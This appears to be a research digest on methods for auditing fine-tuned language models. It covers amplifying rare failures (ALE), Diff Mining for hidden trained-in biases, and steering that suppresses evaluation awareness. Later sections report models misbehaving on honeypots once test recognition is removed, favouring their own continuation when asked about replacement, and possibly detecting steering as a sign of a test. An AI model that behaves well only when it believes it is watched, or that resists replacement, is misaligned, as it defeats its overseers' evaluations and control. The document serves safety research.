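Reversing the difference can help measure a failure that safety training has made rare. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) make the failure common, measure how often it happens, and extrapolate back to the rare rate. In their main example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret tokens in the same amount of time whatever they contain. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the running time of that test can leak information about the tokens.

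The first step is to amplify the failure. If p is a token's probability before the safety fine-tuning and p_safe its probability afterward, the amplified model uses

new probability ∝ p × (p / p_safe)^α

Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and α = 0 gives the earlier one. Raising α above 0 moves the result further from the fine-tuned model, which should make the failure more common.

The second step is to find a good strength without checking any replies for failures. ALE samples about 128 replies at each of a range of strengths and measures D, the KL divergence from the model at α = 0. Let P be the failure rate at some strength and q the rate at α = 0. If amplification changed only how often failures occur, and not which failures or which correct answers the model writes, then

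D = P log(P/q) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − q))

Once every reply is a failure, P is 1 and D stops rising at log(1/q). A plateau at 9.2, for instance, would mean that q is about 0.0001. Once q is known, the formula gives an estimate of P for every other measured D. These estimates are crude because amplification also changes which failures occur, so ALE uses them only to decide where to measure. It looks for a range in which the logarithm of the estimated rate rises almost linearly and picks the upper end of that range, which was α = 4.5 in the example.

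In the third step, ALE samples 1,024 replies at that strength and checks each one. In the example, 124 of them failed, or 12%. Extrapolating also requires the slope of log P, which would normally mean measuring at several strengths. ALE gets it from the same 124 failures. P is the sum of the probabilities of all failing replies, so the slope of log P equals the average rate at which the log-probability of a failing reply changes with α. For one reply, that rate is a sum over its tokens. Each token contributes its log-ratio, log p − log p_safe, minus the average log-ratio of all the tokens that the amplified model might have chosen instead. The estimate at another strength b is then

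log P(b) ≈ log P(4.5) + (b − 4.5) × slope

If the slope were 1.5, the rate at b = −1 would be about 3 in 100,000. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of three, because the extrapolation covers a distance of 5.5.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The median error was a factor of about 1.4, and the lowest rates were a few in 100,000. By contrast, checking 1,024 ordinary replies per target revealed no failures for 30 of the 49 targets in the simpler tests.

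The tests compared ALE's estimates with direct counts, which had to include at least five failures for each of the 41 targets. The method's accuracy is therefore unknown for rarer failures, where developers would need it most. All the tests used fixed prompts and short pieces of code from one model. ALE estimates how often a model fails on a given prompt, but it doesn't search for unusual prompts that make the model fail.

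The earlier paper *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri (2026), extrapolates along a similar path. They mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose refusal direction had been removed, and used the mixtures to predict how often the original would comply with a harmful prompt. Reichherzer and colleagues tested this approach by fitting a line through results at four strengths. Its median error was a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for ALE with the same total number of checked replies.

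### When the extrapolation fails

Extrapolation fails if the logarithm of the failure rate doesn't follow a straight line between the two strengths. The formula guarantees straight lines only for the log-odds between individual tokens. The overall failure rate levels off as it approaches 100%, and a slope measured there is too shallow, so the extrapolated rate is too high. In one task, 698 of the 1,024 amplified replies failed, and ALE would have overestimated the true rates by factors of 11 and 71. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half the replies fail, a rule that Reichherzer and colleagues added after seeing the direct counts for this task. In the simpler tests, raising the chosen strength by 1 left only 6 of 35 estimates within a factor of three.

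The amplified model may also fail in a different way from the fine-tuned one. In a file-conversion task, the expected failure was using an unsafe loading function, but all the failures that Reichherzer and colleagues counted in two fine-tuned checkpoints used the safe function and mishandled an error. ALE's estimate was 12% of the counted rate for one checkpoint and 86% for the other. The closer estimate was probably partly luck, because none of the five failing programs counted for that checkpoint appeared among the amplified failures.

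ALE cross-checks its estimate with importance sampling, which reweights each amplified failure by how likely the fine-tuned model would be to write it. This method doesn't assume a straight line, but it misses failures that the amplified model rarely writes. For the first checkpoint, its estimate was only 4% of the rate found by counting. A large gap between the two estimates is a reason to distrust both. A developer should also read some of the amplified failures to check whether they are the kind that matters.

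### Reading the differences directly

Amplification works only if the generated text stays coherent at the strength needed to bring out a behavior. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) avoids this limit by not generating text. It runs the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web pages, typically the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 pages. At each position it records the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, and then lists the tokens recorded most often.

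The method can pick up preferences that are invisible in the training data. One model had learned to prefer cats from number sequences written by another model, without any text about animals. Its list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". Another model, trained to keep the word "smile" secret, produced "selfies", "emojis" and "photos", which suggest the subject but don't reveal the word.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases, which further training had taught it to conceal. The biases were toward things reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. Diff Mining's list contained tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". This count is generous because it relies on already knowing the biases. For example, "Math" counts toward a bias in favor of reassuring users that math can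 be difficult, which nobody would guess from the token. Diff Mining gives an auditor subjects to investigate, but the auditor still has to find the behavior.

The choice of text also affects which clues appear. Multilingual text brought out words for colors, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and arithmetic problems brought out "odds", which matched a bias about probabilities. An auditor who used only English web pages would have missed both clues.

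Fine-tuning leaves traces in activations too. Kocher and colleagues describe the Activation Difference Lens, a method by Minder and colleagues. It averages the difference between two models' activations on unrelated text, then translates the average into tokens and also uses it as a steering vector. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that an adapter can shift the activations at almost every token along the same line, whatever the text is about.

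Minder and colleagues also argue that such traces are unrealistically clear in models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject, so a method that succeeds on them may not work on ordinary models. Adding unrelated text to the training data makes the traces fainter. Kocher and colleagues tested both methods on small Qwen models that had learned false facts about baking cakes, with up to twice as much unrelated text mixed in. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every mixture, and an AI agent that saw its list guessed the training subject more accurately.

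Looking inside a model is not always necessary. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved baseline using a language model did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and typically described differences more abstractly. The comparison did not cover Diff Mining, but a developer should try a simple baseline before relying on any of these methods.

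### Subtracting the suspicion of a test

Many models behave better when they recognize a test, so a test can make them look safer than they are. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". They usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions that it is being tested, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterward, but mentioned them spontaneously only 2.3% of the time. For Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.5% and 11.0%.

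Steering is one way to study how a model would behave if it were unaware of being tested. Anthropic built vectors from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and from sparse autoencoder features for fake or fictional content. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested on more than 80% of 100 honeypot prompts and never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made it mention testing less often. Subtracting some of them also made it misbehave, on as many as 8% or 9% of the prompts. None of ten random features made it misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts without steering.

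The random features are a good control for the other features, which had the same length, but a weaker one for the vectors from prompt pairs, whose lengths varied. Luo and colleagues found that even vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Anthropic also acknowledges that a vector could combine awareness of testing with ethical behavior, or that steering could weaken the model's reasoning. The 8% or 9% is therefore evidence that the perfect score depended partly on recognizing the test, but it isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. On a test about financial crimes, the steered model still never misbehaved.

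Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, although this awareness has had only modest effects on its behavior so far.

Suppressing awareness did not reveal more misbehavior in a test of self-preservation. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the current system and once as its replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model favored whichever system it was playing.

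| Model | No steering | Awareness suppressed | Awareness increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7% | 56.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 33.2% | 22.4% | 27.0% |

Migliarini and colleagues found no evidence that models hide self-preservation because they recognize the test. But the models showed little awareness to suppress, since only about 1% of either model's outputs contained phrases about being tested, and suppression lowered the Llama model's share only from 0.8% to 0.7%. Qwen's rate also varied too much between runs (a standard deviation of 15 points) to draw much from its changes. The drop to 39.9% in the Llama model suggests that awareness can lower the score when it is present, though confirming this would require a comparison with a random vector of matched strength. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned testing much more often, in 9.4% of its outputs, but the researchers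 could not steer it.

### Vectors compared with prompts

To test steering against a known signal, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognizes a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried to remove the symbol, either by adding a sentence to the system prompt or by steering with a vector built from prompts about testing and deployment. The table shows how often the symbol appeared, in percent:

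| Questions | No steering | Prompt: "deployment" | Prompt: "not an evaluation" | Vector toward deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| WildChat (real user chats) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The vector worked much less well than telling the model it was not being evaluated, but better than the deployment prompt on all 14 sets of questions. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, which may explain why the deployment prompt did so little. Telling the model it was not being evaluated may have worked so well because training had tied the symbol directly to the idea of evaluation. The researchers also limited the vector's effect by choosing a steering strength that preserved the model's other abilities.

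The vector's direction also didn't help detect awareness. Donnelly and colleagues used it to predict, just before the model began its reasoning, whether the symbol would appear. Its median score was 0.485, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A vector can evidently change a behavior without predicting when it normally occurs. If a model mentions testing less often after a subtraction, that alone doesn't show that the vector represents the model's awareness.

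A model that can detect steering could take it as a sign of a test, because ordinary users can't steer a model's activations. This could happen even when the vector is meant to make the situation seem real. Researchers have trained models to detect steering, which doesn't show that released models can already do it, but developers could check. They could ask a model whether anyone is altering its activations, both with and without steering, and include random vectors of matched strength. If its answers were better than chance, good behavior under steering would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.
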